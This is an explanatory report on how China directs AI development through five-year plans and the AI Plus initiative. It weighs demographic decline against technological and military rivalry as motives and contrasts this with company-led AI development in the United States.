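# China's state-directed AI strategy, its demographic motives, and company-led development in the United States

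## How AI is built, and who decides in each country

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but they organise its development differently. The Chinese government treats AI as part of its economic strategy. It includes AI in national plans, funds its development and regulates it, at a time when the country's population is shrinking and ageing. In the United States, private companies funded by investors and customers make most of the decisions. People often call China's approach "state-directed" and the American approach "company-led". State direction means a government's use of plans, money, purchasing, regulation and political signals to steer what firms and officials do, whether or not it owns the firms. By that definition, both countries have some state direction, and the extent in each has to be established from evidence.

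### What goes into an AI model

Building a large AI model takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and money. The chips are specialised processors, and a leading lab needs tens of thousands of them working together in data centres. The processing capacity they provide is usually called compute. Electricity runs and cools the chips. The data includes text, code, images and recordings, and labs now add material that other models generate. Researchers design the model and choose what it learns from. Money pays for all of these, but it is hard to buy chips that a foreign government forbids its firms to sell. The United States has put China in that position since October 2022 through export controls, which restrict the sale or remote use of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

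An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one), measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. Running the model, or inference, uses the parameters to respond to a request without changing them. A lab pays for training before it earns anything from the model, and the cost of inference grows with every user.

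As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and 2 × 10¹¹ for each token it later handles. After about 30 trillion tokens, running the model has taken as much computation as training it, and a popular model can now reach that point quickly. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported that a single model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek processed 41 trillion tokens in one week of October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Engineers can reduce the computation needed for repeated text, so the actual total is lower than this estimate. Still, a shortage of chips limits both a country's ability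 to train models and its ability to run them for users.

Developing frontier models, the most capable at a given time, requires different things from spreading their use. Frontier work needs concentrated compute and a fairly small number of specialists. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its makers to ordinary firms, households and public bodies, needs cheap models, software that suits a clinic or a steel mill, and managers willing to reorganise work around it. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, contrasts China's attention to diffusion in particular industries with the billions the United States is spending on the pursuit of superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, describes the American emphasis on frontier models as a bet that may be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters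 so that others can run and adapt them. The difference is one of emphasis, since Chinese labs also build very capable models and American labs also sell to ordinary businesses.

### How a priority travels in China

The Communist Party acts first, and its Central Committee approved proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026 to 2030, in late October 2025. Pei's *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis* (2025) found them close in substance to the proposals of five years earlier, with the same strategy of development built around security. The State Council, China's cabinet, must then prepare the plan in line with the Party's decisions, and its planning department, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), drafts it with other ministries, according to GMT8 Press' *Legislation clearly outlines how the national development plan is formulated* (2026).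 The legislature votes last, and *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that senior Party leaders have largely settled the parameters before the legislators meet.

Ministries turn the plan into programmes for their own industries. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) describes an example from October 2026. A State Council meeting called for applications to drive technical innovation under AI Plus, China's programme for spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. The next day, the industry ministry published an "AI Plus Software" plan. Its goals for 2028 are AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software firms and 100 flagship applications of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The market regulator added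 three guidelines on standards for datasets and for judging how mature a system is. The ministry must have started writing its plan well before the meeting, so the meeting was at least partly a public signal that the cabinet backed work already under way.

Under the 15th Five-Year Plan, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, provincial governments submit their own development plans to the planners in Beijing for alignment, then guide the plans of the cities and counties below them. They still have some choice over their priorities. Chongqing, a municipality in the southwest, has issued its own five-year AI plan, which favours industry-specific agents and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) describes that plan and more than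 30 national "pilot bases", where firms try out AI applications before wider use. At one in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is preparing 20 demonstration projects in industrial software.

State-owned firms run much of China's power grid, railways, telecommunications and banking, and the Party has a say in who manages them. They are therefore the customers a ministry can most easily pressure, though that does not make them eager buyers. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, the consultant Kendra Schaefer cites an estimate that about 28% of Chinese computing use has moved to the cloud, against roughly 60% in the United States. Schaefer attributes the gap to years in which state firms and agencies preferred to keep computers on their own premises.

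China's private labs choose their models, hire their researchers and raise money from investors; two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, have sold shares to the public. But the state can stop them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, in which regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and the authorities halted the stock market debut of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute. Companies and scholars can also influence the state. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no lab could have done. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, and the final rules that July were softer.

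### The documents, from 2017 to 2026

Four documents mark the course of Chinese policy.

| Date | Document | Status | Headline aims for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council plan | Global leadership by 2030 |
| March 2024 | Government work report | Premier's annual report to the legislature | First mention of AI Plus in the report |
| August 2025 | Opinions on AI Plus | State Council guidance to every province and ministry | Six fields; 70% penetration of smart terminals and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
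| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National plan with the legislature's approval | Full implementation of AI Plus |

The agency leading China's AI policy has changed since 2017, and so has the policy's purpose. According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry coordinated the 2017 plan and treated AI as a research and investment drive. Local governments competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. Private investors also contributed, and Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% the year before. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration dominated, and its main concern was controlling what people see online. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Chinese economy was slowing badly. The leadership wanted to catch up and increase growth, so it gave a larger role to the NDRC, an economic planning agency.

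AI Plus came out of that last turn. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The Council presents AI as a way to speed up "new quality productive forces", the leadership's name for growth that comes from technology and efficiency instead of more labour and capital. Its goal is for China to have fully entered what it calls the intelligent economy and smart society by 2035. It also lists the inputs to AI that the state should supply: better models, datasets, chips and computing clusters, trained people, and patient capital (money that can wait for a return). A separate section covers open-source development.

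According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026 and on the same day passed a National Development Planning Law, which sets out how such plans are made. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The new plan has a chapter on compute, algorithms and data, and a separate box on AI Plus that repeats the six fields. The number of mentions measures attention rather than spending, but the increase is large and fits the rest of the text, which mentions AI in passages on farming, clinics and the policing of markets.

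### Why the targets work as signals

China's first five-year plan, in 1953, followed the Soviet model, but the system has since moved a long way from it. Harris (2026) notes in *Plenums and Plans in China* that by the 2000s detailed growth targets mattered less than broad priorities. The old planning commission became the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) in 2003. In 2006 the government changed the word for "plan" in the five-year plan's title from *jihua* to *guihua*, which suggests looser, strategic guidance.

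The current plan has 20 headline indicators. Eight are binding, and they cover schooling, carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The other twelve are "anticipatory", meaning that planners expect these results and will try to encourage them. No indicator measures AI. The closest is an anticipatory one, the share of core digital industries in national output, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. According to EUCLERA's translation, officials must divide up the binding targets and assign responsibility for them, but for industrial development they only have to create favourable conditions.

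The AI Plus percentages are even looser. The State Council did not specify what they are percentages of, and 70% of households, 70% of firms and 70% of devices on sale would be very different goals. Arcesati calls the figures aspirational and says Beijing uses them to show Party officials and companies where it wants effort to go, while the plans of particular industries and provinces contain the detail. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, similarly regards five-year plans in general as high-level guidance.

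People respond to non-binding targets partly because doing so can help their careers and bring in money. Every region and department reports to the Party's Central Committee on how it is carrying out the plan, so officials who want promotion have a reason to show progress. The planners promise that central funds will go first to the plan's priorities, and Triolo notes that some large banks were aiming in March 2026 for growth of around 30% in loans to innovative firms. Money is also why companies outside the state read the plan. Ginger Cheng, chief executive of the bank DBS China, calls it a "metronome" for the timing of the bank's investments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

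Local governments can also respond too strongly to a signal from Beijing, or in the wrong way. Schaefer describes them racing to build data centres to meet digital targets, often with little regard for the local grid or demand. The new plan calls for "orderly" construction, which Schaefer reads as Beijing taking back control over where the centres go.

The new planning law could tighten the system further. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) describes it as an effort to centralise power, since it takes away some of the freedom of local governments and ministries to alter plans as they go. But the law may not change much. chinapolicy's *5 year planning less mechanism more* reports that NDRC head Zheng Shanjie wants to link plan results to officials' performance reviews, and that leaders have asked for this many times before. Even strict enforcement would not turn the AI percentages into quotas,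 though it would make it harder for a province to ignore the direction they point in.

### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, the leaders of AI labs choose what to build, without a government plan directing them. Several are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, observes that Americans discussing AGI mostly react to what the labs announce, whereas in China officials signal their priorities to companies.

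A lab gets much of its compute from hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres. The hyperscalers decide how many centres to build and where, and some also invest in the labs they supply. Venture funds, shareholders and lenders provide the remaining money, and any of them can refuse to fund the next round. Revenue from customers eventually has to justify the spending, and it is far higher for the leading American labs than for their Chinese competitors. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an estimated $105 billion, nearly ten times that of the six Chinese firms in the comparison.

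Companies lead AI development in the United States, but government also shapes it. The federal government controls chip exports, buys AI for its own agencies and the military, and pays for research. State governments regulate electric utilities and pass their own AI laws. Chorzempa compares the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan with China's new five-year plan and finds them more alike than their reputations suggest. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and diffusion, and favour open models. But the American plan mainly aims to remove obstacles for companies, while the Chinese plan commits the government to developing chips, computing networks and a national data market.

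### The leading labs in late 2026

Three American companies compete to build the most advanced models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, places xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia behind them. The Chinese field is much more crowded. Its specialists include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which are the best known abroad, as well as StepFun and MiniMax. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have their own models, as do the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, likens the newest entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build language models from scratch. The origins of the Chinese companies don't look much like central planning. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai grew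 out of Tsinghua University.

The American labs have a short lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled more than four times as many tokens as American ones in the October week that Chu reported. OpenRouter's customers are developers comparing prices, and its count excludes the large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which helps explain why token use there differs so much from the revenue figures.

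Observers explain what drives the two countries in four main ways:

- China is building AI chiefly to do the work of people its shrinking and ageing population will no longer supply.
- China is pursuing technological and military leadership, and would be doing so whatever was happening to its population.
- Chinese companies lead, and the state follows by backing what they have already shown to work.
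- Company-led development, as practised in the United States, produces better AI sooner than state direction can, because firms compete for customers and risk their investors' money.

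## The view that China is building AI to replace missing workers

China's working-age population is falling by more than six million people a year, and some analysts treat this as the main reason for the state's interest in AI. As early as 2020, ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation* described addressing looming labour-market problems as one of the most important uses that government planners had in mind for AI. The fullest recent statement of this view is Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* (2025), a brief that the research firm first sent to subscribers the day after the State Council published its AI Plus guidance. Trivium noted that the guidance never mentions AGI and concluded that the real contest for China is "the race against the ticking clock of China's demographic and economic challenges". It called geopolitics very important, but only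 part of the picture.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The number of people of working age is falling and will keep falling for decades.
2. The economy must keep growing, because the leadership wants China to be a moderately developed country by 2035.
3. More births cannot supply workers until the 2040s, and few people immigrate.
4. Each remaining worker must therefore produce more.
5. AI is the likeliest way to bring that about across the whole economy.
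6. So the state promotes AI, and cares most about its spread into ordinary workplaces.

The population data behind this argument are solid. The link from population to AI policy is looser.

### The population figures

China's population fell by 3.39 million in 2025 to 1.405 billion, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The country had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths, and 23% of the population was aged 60 or over. Births were down 1.62 million from 2024, and the population shrank for the fourth year running, according to Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern-era low in 2025* (2026).

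China had 851 million people aged 16 to 59 at the end of 2025, down about 6.6 million from 858 million a year earlier. The number is falling because more people turn 60 each year than turn 16. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 852.4 million for 1 November, so the decline over the last two months of the year was in line with the annual pace.

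Everyone who will turn 16 by the end of 2041 is already alive. China had 230 million children under 16 at the end of 2025, an average of 14.4 million for each year of age, and births in 2025 were little more than half of that. The flow of young people into the workforce will therefore shrink sharply by 2041, whatever happens to the birth rate now. A baby boom starting tomorrow would add no workers until the 2040s, and in the meantime some of the parents would probably work less. Nor is immigration filling the gap. In the United Nations projection that Worldometer's *China Population* reproduces, about 200,000 more people leave China each year than arrive. The main figures in that projection, the UN's medium one from 2024, are:

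| Year | Population | Median age | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.398 billion | 42.9 | 1.06 |
| 2035 | 1.373 billion | 45.8 | 1.10 |
| 2050 | 1.260 billion | 52.1 | 1.18 |

The UN expects China's population to be 633 million in 2100, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Sun (2024) reported in *China's population facing largest absolute population loss, UN says* that the UN saw a 50% chance of China losing more than half its people by then. Trivium's figure for 2100 is higher, at just under 800 million, and probably comes from an earlier UN revision.

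The projections for 2035 are much more reliable than those for 2100, because everyone who will be working in 2035 has already been born. The later projections depend on future fertility, which the UN assumes will recover slightly. If it doesn't, the figures for the second half of the century are too high. Trivium puts the fertility rate at 1.0 children per woman in 2024, compared with the 2.1 needed to keep the population stable. Ageing is more certain. Trivium cites a forecast that people over 60 will make up 32.5% of the population by 2035. Applied to the UN's total for that year, that share is about 446 million people, roughly 123 million more than in 2025.

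### How much more each worker would have to produce

Total output is the number of working-age people multiplied by the output per working-age person. If output grows at rate g, the working-age population at rate n and output per working-age person at rate p, then:

(1 + g) = (1 + n) × (1 + p)

A fall of 6.6 million from 858 million is a 0.77% decline in the working-age population. Trivium gives the leadership's growth goal as an average of at least 4.5% a year through 2035. If the working-age population keeps shrinking by 0.77% a year, output per working-age person would have to grow by about 5.3% a year to meet that goal (1.045 ÷ 0.9923 − 1). Over ten years, that is a rise of 68%, compared with 55% if the working-age population were stable.

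Most of the 5.3% therefore comes from the growth goal, and only 0.8 percentage points from the shrinking workforce. A government with the same goal and a stable workforce would also want technology that made workers more productive. The arithmetic is good evidence that population decline makes the need more urgent, but weaker evidence that China would care less about AI without that decline.

A rate of 5.3% would not be unusual by recent standards either. The economy grew by 5.0% in 2025, which by the same formula required output per working-age person to rise by about 5.8%. Sustaining such growth for another decade would be difficult. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of Chinese economists, found several who think investment-led growth is nearing its limits, because demand is weak and each new factory or railway adds less than the last.

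The goal looks a little easier when measured per person, because a falling population leaves fewer people to share the output. Under the 15th Five-Year Plan, China is to lay the foundation for doubling output per head between 2020 and 2035. But the working-age population fell faster than the total population in 2025, by 0.77% compared with 0.24%. At those rates, output per working-age person must grow about half a percentage point faster each year than output per head.

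Among other things, the formula ignores the difference between people of working age and people with jobs. China had 725 million employed people at the end of 2025, including some aged 60 or over. If another 6.6 million people found work, less than 1% of that number, they would offset one year's fall in the working-age population, though the country would need the same increase every year. Raising the retirement age works in this way, and the plan continues the gradual increase now under way. The Star's *Barclays says robots may offset 60% of China's population slump* (2026) reported a Barclays forecast that the labour force might shrink by 37 million within a decade if the participation rate stays at 65%. At the 2025 pace, the number of people aged 16 to 59 would fall by about 63 million in ten years. The two figures count different groups, and neither measures how many jobs would go unfilled.

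Output also depends on workers' hours and skills. A worker who moves from a 50-hour week to a 40-hour week produces less without leaving the workforce, and a better-educated one may produce more in the same time. People entering the workforce have generally spent longer at school than those retiring. Average schooling in the working-age population is 11.3 years, and the plan sets a binding target of 11.7 by 2030. Kruger (2023), in *Can Robots Help Mitigate China's Demographic Decline?*, lists longer careers, better education, more efficient production and better tools as ways to offset a smaller workforce. AI could contribute to several of these, but most would help without it.

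Age groups also differ in size, so the 0.77% rate will not repeat exactly. The rate in any year depends on how many people were born 60 years earlier and how many 16 years earlier. Fewer than eight million people will enter the working-age population in 2041, when the small group born in 2025 turns 16.

### New quality productive forces

The official answer to all this is the "new quality productive forces" that AI Plus is meant to speed up. Trivium describes the idea as a strategy to raise total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It rises, for example, when a factory makes more goods with the same staff, hours and machines. Better software, management, training or laws can all cause such an increase.

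Economists estimate it by subtraction. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that half of national income goes to labour and half to capital. Then:

growth in output = growth in total factor productivity + ½ growth in capital + ½ growth in labour

A 0.77% annual decline in labour lowers growth by about 0.4 percentage points. This is less than the 0.8 points calculated earlier because each remaining worker has more machines, which offsets part of the loss. China can make up the 0.4 points by investing still more or by raising total factor productivity. Raising productivity is more attractive because the returns on investment are falling.

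Trivium connects this to AI through an explanatory note in which the NDRC wrote, "AI Plus can reshape the path to improving total factor productivity." Xi Jinping had already said in April 2025 that new quality productive forces needed a more prominent place in the coming five-year plan. The NDRC note is the best direct evidence that officials see AI as a way to raise output per worker. It does not show that population decline is their motive, since they could have written the same sentence about a country with plenty of young people.

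One of the plan's headline indicators comes closer to supporting this view. In EUCLERA's translation, labour productivity should grow faster than the economy in every year to 2030, which is possible only if the number of workers falls. In 2025, labour productivity rose by 6.1% and the economy by 5.0%, which implies about 1% fewer workers. The planners therefore expect the workforce to shrink. They also want total factor productivity to rise steadily but set no numerical target.

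Official statistics are a poor guide to whether the strategy is working. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports on new quality productive forces mainly by giving the output of favoured industries. In 2025, high-tech manufacturing grew by 9.4%, and factories made 18.6 million service robots, 16.1% more than the year before. A country can make many more robots without its own workers becoming more productive, especially if it exports the robots.

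### More births, care for the old and a more productive workforce

Chinese officials discuss population in terms of "high-quality population development". Xi introduced the idea in a May 2023 speech to the Party's economic commission. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech in November 2024, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. Xi wanted population policy to move from mainly controlling numbers to improving the population's quality, stabilising its size and balancing its structure. "Quality" here means education, health and moral standards.

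Xi was less pessimistic about the shrinking population than many foreign commentators. He acknowledged in the speech that it would mean fewer workers and weaker consumption and investment, but he thought it would also relieve pressure on the environment and push the economy to use its resources better. In his view, the labour force was still large enough, and officials should reject both "population determinism" and the opposite belief that population does not matter.

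The phrase covers three goals that are easy to run together, and AI bears on each of them differently.

The government wants to stabilise the number of births by making children cheaper to raise, and AI can do little to help with this. The Standard's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* (2026) reported a Reuters estimate that measures to boost births, including a national child subsidy and free medical care during pregnancy, could cost about 180 billion yuan in 2026. That is around 0.13% of the previous year's national output.

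The government wants nursing beds to make up 73% of care-home beds by 2030, up from 68%. Some of its eldercare programmes involve robots and monitoring devices, but a robot that helps an old person out of bed does not necessarily raise economic growth. Tianzeng Xu, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, argues in comments on a University of Hong Kong website that if technology outpaces ageing by enough, higher productivity could help keep the pension system solvent.

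The argument about missing workers depends on the goal of a more productive workforce. In the speech, Xi proposed to reach that goal through schooling, health care, later retirement, more jobs for women and further migration to the cities, and did not mention AI. The speech came ten months before AI Plus first appeared in a government work report, so the omission is weak evidence about later policy. But the 2026 plan also treats population and AI largely separately. Its part on population covers births, schools, hospitals and care, while AI Plus is in the part on digital development.

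### The clauses on labour shortages

Officials briefly connect AI with missing workers in two of the main policy documents. In its 2025 guidance on AI Plus, the State Council encouraged the use of AI agents and other new forms of work in jobs that are short of workers or dangerous. In a similar passage about robots and other machines, in the five-year plan's box on AI Plus, officials foresee "embodied intelligence being deployed in sectors facing labor shortages or high-risk working conditions".

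These clauses are the clearest textual support for the view, but they are narrow, and both come under people's livelihoods rather than industry. Both cover dangerous work and particular jobs that are hard to fill, which countries with growing populations can have too. The same paragraph of the State Council's text also calls for AI to create jobs and for innovation to be directed where it will create the most jobs. Where the five-year plan covers humanoid robots as a product, it treats them as a new industry to develop and sell, and does not mention a labour shortage.

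Trivium's point about AGI has also weakened since August 2025. The leadership's headline documents used to omit AGI, but the plan that followed in March 2026 includes "exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan still gives far more space to the less ambitious goal of spreading AI through the economy.

### What economists make of it

In *Cai Fang*, the translated introduction to a new book on AI and employment, the labour economist Cai (2026) accepts much of the argument. Cai, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes that China's population is ageing further and its labour shortages are getting worse, and wants the country to use AI and new quality productive forces to sustain growth and reach the income level of a moderately developed country by 2035.

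But Cai worries mainly about job losses. Employers cannot fill some vacancies while many applicants, especially young graduates, cannot find work. A national total of working-age people does not show this mismatch, since an unemployed accountant cannot simply replace a retiring welder. Cai expects AI to destroy jobs sooner and in larger numbers than it creates them, at first mostly replacing less-skilled workers while creating jobs for people with more education. In the 2025 sample survey, only 272 million people, fewer than one in five of the population, had a college or university education. In June 2026, Cai proposed living wages, pensions for all older people and broader income support, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026).

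Cai also doubts the economic theory behind the view. Under the theory of induced technological change, inventors respond to whatever is scarce, so a country short of workers develops machines that save labour. Cai thinks the theory explains less than it used to because AI eases such shortages in general. A simpler problem is that a company will replace workers with AI whenever AI is cheaper, whether or not workers are hard to find.

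Recent prices do not suggest a general shortage of workers. Consumer prices were flat in 2025 and factory prices fell by 2.6%, whereas a widespread labour shortage would normally push wages and prices up. The five-year plan lists "abundant human resources" among China's strengths and describes strong supply and weak demand. Farquharson found that Chinese economists nearly all expect AI to hurt employment in the near term and weaken demand further. Ageing may encourage companies to automate, but it can also leave them with fewer customers. Huang Yiping, an economist on the central bank's monetary policy committee, wants the AI push to be "job-oriented" (Peking University, *Economist Huang Yiping on why China's AI push must be 'job-oriented'*, 2025).

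The government has begun to share the concern. On 23 October 2026 the State Council told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast they bring AI into industries that employ many people, and to disrupt workers as little as possible. Farquharson calls this the first clear request from such a senior body to slow adoption, though overall policy still favours spreading AI. If officials saw AI mainly as a replacement for missing workers, they would have less reason to protect existing ones. That view could still be right if most of the shortage is yet to come, and the population figures suggest that much of it is. In that case, the state would be preparing for the 2030s and 2040s while trying not to add to unemployment now.

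A comparison with China's neighbours supports a milder version of the argument. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) finds that the governments of South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore all treat AI as a way to cope with scarce labour. It describes the problem as increasingly "to find workers at all", but stresses that these governments mostly want AI to help workers do more and to move them to where they are needed, rather than to replace them. The paper's evidence on China is thinner than on some of the others. It cites a Taiwanese training programme that explicitly gives ageing as its reason, while its section on China mostly covers a "smart society", retraining and monitoring AI's effects on jobs.

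An ageing population gives a government a reason to want AI in factories and hospitals, but it does not determine how far the state will direct the companies that build it. Japan is also short of workers, yet its government intervenes less than China's or South Korea's and mostly encourages companies to adapt by themselves.

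## The view that China is pursuing technological and military leadership

Other observers think rivalry with the United States explains China's AI policy better than demographics do. In their account, the leadership wants technology that foreign governments cannot withhold, stronger armed forces and a leading position in the world, and would want these things even if the workforce were growing. In 2017, five years before the total population began to fall, the State Council published a plan that aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. This timing is only weak evidence for their view, because the working-age population had been shrinking since about 2012.

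Xi explained the reasoning in October 2018 to the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes him calling AI "a key strategic lever" for taking the initiative in global technological competition. Xi also expected AI to upgrade industry and raise productivity. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must "win the advantage" in AI and called for basic hardware and software under China's own control. The passages Johnson quotes do not mention a shortage of workers, but Johnson chose them to support an argument about rivalry.

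The timing of later changes in China's plans fits either view. Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls the 2026 five-year plan sharper and more security-driven than the 2021 plan, which officials drafted before the American chip controls and before competition over generative AI began. But the chip controls, the release of ChatGPT and the start of China's current population decline all came in 2022.

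### Self-reliance

The case for rivalry is strongest where the state accepts higher costs to avoid depending on foreigners. Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, describes a finance ministry proposal for government buyers to treat domestic products as 20% cheaper than their actual price when comparing bids. Under that rule, a Chinese product could cost up to 25% more than a foreign one and still win (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Sun also cites reports of energy subsidies that cut power costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI processors.

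Population decline alone gives no reason to prefer Chinese chips, because a government that only wanted AI in short-staffed workplaces would look for the cheapest computing, wherever the chips came from. Paying extra for domestic chips makes more sense as insurance against a foreign government cutting off the supply, which the United States has partly done. The two motives can overlap, since a hospital that uses AI in place of nurses it cannot hire also needs a secure supply of chips.

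The plan's most quoted phrase on this subject, a pledge of "extraordinary measures", is narrower than some reports suggest. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes the measures as support for China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In EUCLERA's translation, the clause applies "unconventional measures" to integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It does not list AI, though AI depends on chips and basic software. The Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), does apply the same adjective to AI in a passage on adding urgently needed university subjects, such as AI and integrated circuits. The exceptional effort is thus mainly for things China has had to get from abroad, and for training people.

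Planners also hope to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". That phrase comes from the plan's opening survey of China's situation and refers to the whole economy. The forum's Martin Chorzempa points to the military metaphors in the Chinese plan, but also quotes the American AI Action Plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Such language shows that both governments see a contest, but not how much of China's AI policy that contest explains.

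Chinese ambitions seem to have grown. Meicen Sun, an information scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told MIT FutureTech's source that five years ago Chinese science policymakers mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States, but they now see a real chance to lead.

### The armed forces

In the defence part of the five-year plan, planners want to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and ways to counter them, and to build an intelligent military system. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, Nishanth P (2026) describes this as a priority for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networked information.

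In one passage, planners say they want new quality productive forces and "new-type combat capabilities" to strengthen each other, and they promise the military better channels for adopting advanced civilian technology. Supporters of the demographic view read "new quality productive forces" as a plan for productivity, but this passage gives the slogan a military side too. The military programme's stated purpose is to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests. Planners do not present unmanned forces as a substitute for young recruits, although such forces could also serve that purpose.

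This is firm evidence of a military motive, but how far that motive shapes civilian AI policy is less clear. Defence is not one of the six fields of AI Plus, though this is weak evidence against military influence because the armed forces have their own chain of command and procurement. A stronger reason for doubt is that much of what the PLA wants, such as drones that can navigate by themselves, does not require the most capable general models, so a country could pursue military AI seriously without racing to AGI.

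### Johnson's argument that AGI and diffusion are one project

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, thinks Beijing is also pursuing AGI. Johnson says the leadership sees no need to choose between AGI and diffusion. Advances in general models would give China a capability that no foreign supplier could take away. Spreading AI through the economy would bring revenue and political legitimacy, which would help sustain the research.

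If this is right, official enthusiasm for AI in clinics and steel mills is not evidence for or against a race to AGI, because a government would promote these applications whether or not it was pursuing AGI. Johnson therefore needs evidence specific to AGI, and much of it comes from local governments.

The best example of state-backed AGI research is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. Its researchers, under director Song-Chun Zhu, aim to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is close to what Americans usually mean by AGI. In May 2023 the city promised to pool compute, open up training datasets and build platforms for evaluating AGI. Shanghai issued its own AGI programme in April 2025, whose branches include embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

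Other local governments have used the term more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui held "general artificial intelligence" competitions. Inner Mongolia's attracted more than 120 companies, and Anhui's more than 300 project teams. Both were contests for applications, and Anhui offered some winners subsidies if they set up in the province. Anhui seems to have been trying to attract companies more than to build a machine as capable as a person.

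Johnson's reading of AI Plus is the weakest part of the case. The State Council did not mention AGI in its AI Plus guidance, but Johnson argues that the guidance's emphasis on smart terminals and agents effectively made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. The Council did not define what it was counting, so even a phone with an assistant that books train tickets might qualify.

### What the documents say about general AI

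The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, prefers the second meaning because the adjective describes how widely people can use a tool, while American definitions of AGI usually involve human-like intelligence. The plan's next sentence supports this reading, since it uses the same adjective to distinguish general-purpose models from models for one industry. But the Beijing institute with the same term in its name uses it to mean something like human intelligence.

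| Date | Document or occasion | Reference to general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Mathematical models and theory of general AI, as a research topic |
| 2023 | Politburo session | Brief mention |
| August 2025 | AI Plus guidance | None |
| March 2026 | Government work report | None |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, chapter on compute, algorithms and data | "Exploring pathways towards general AI" |
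| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, entry on brain science | Building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" |

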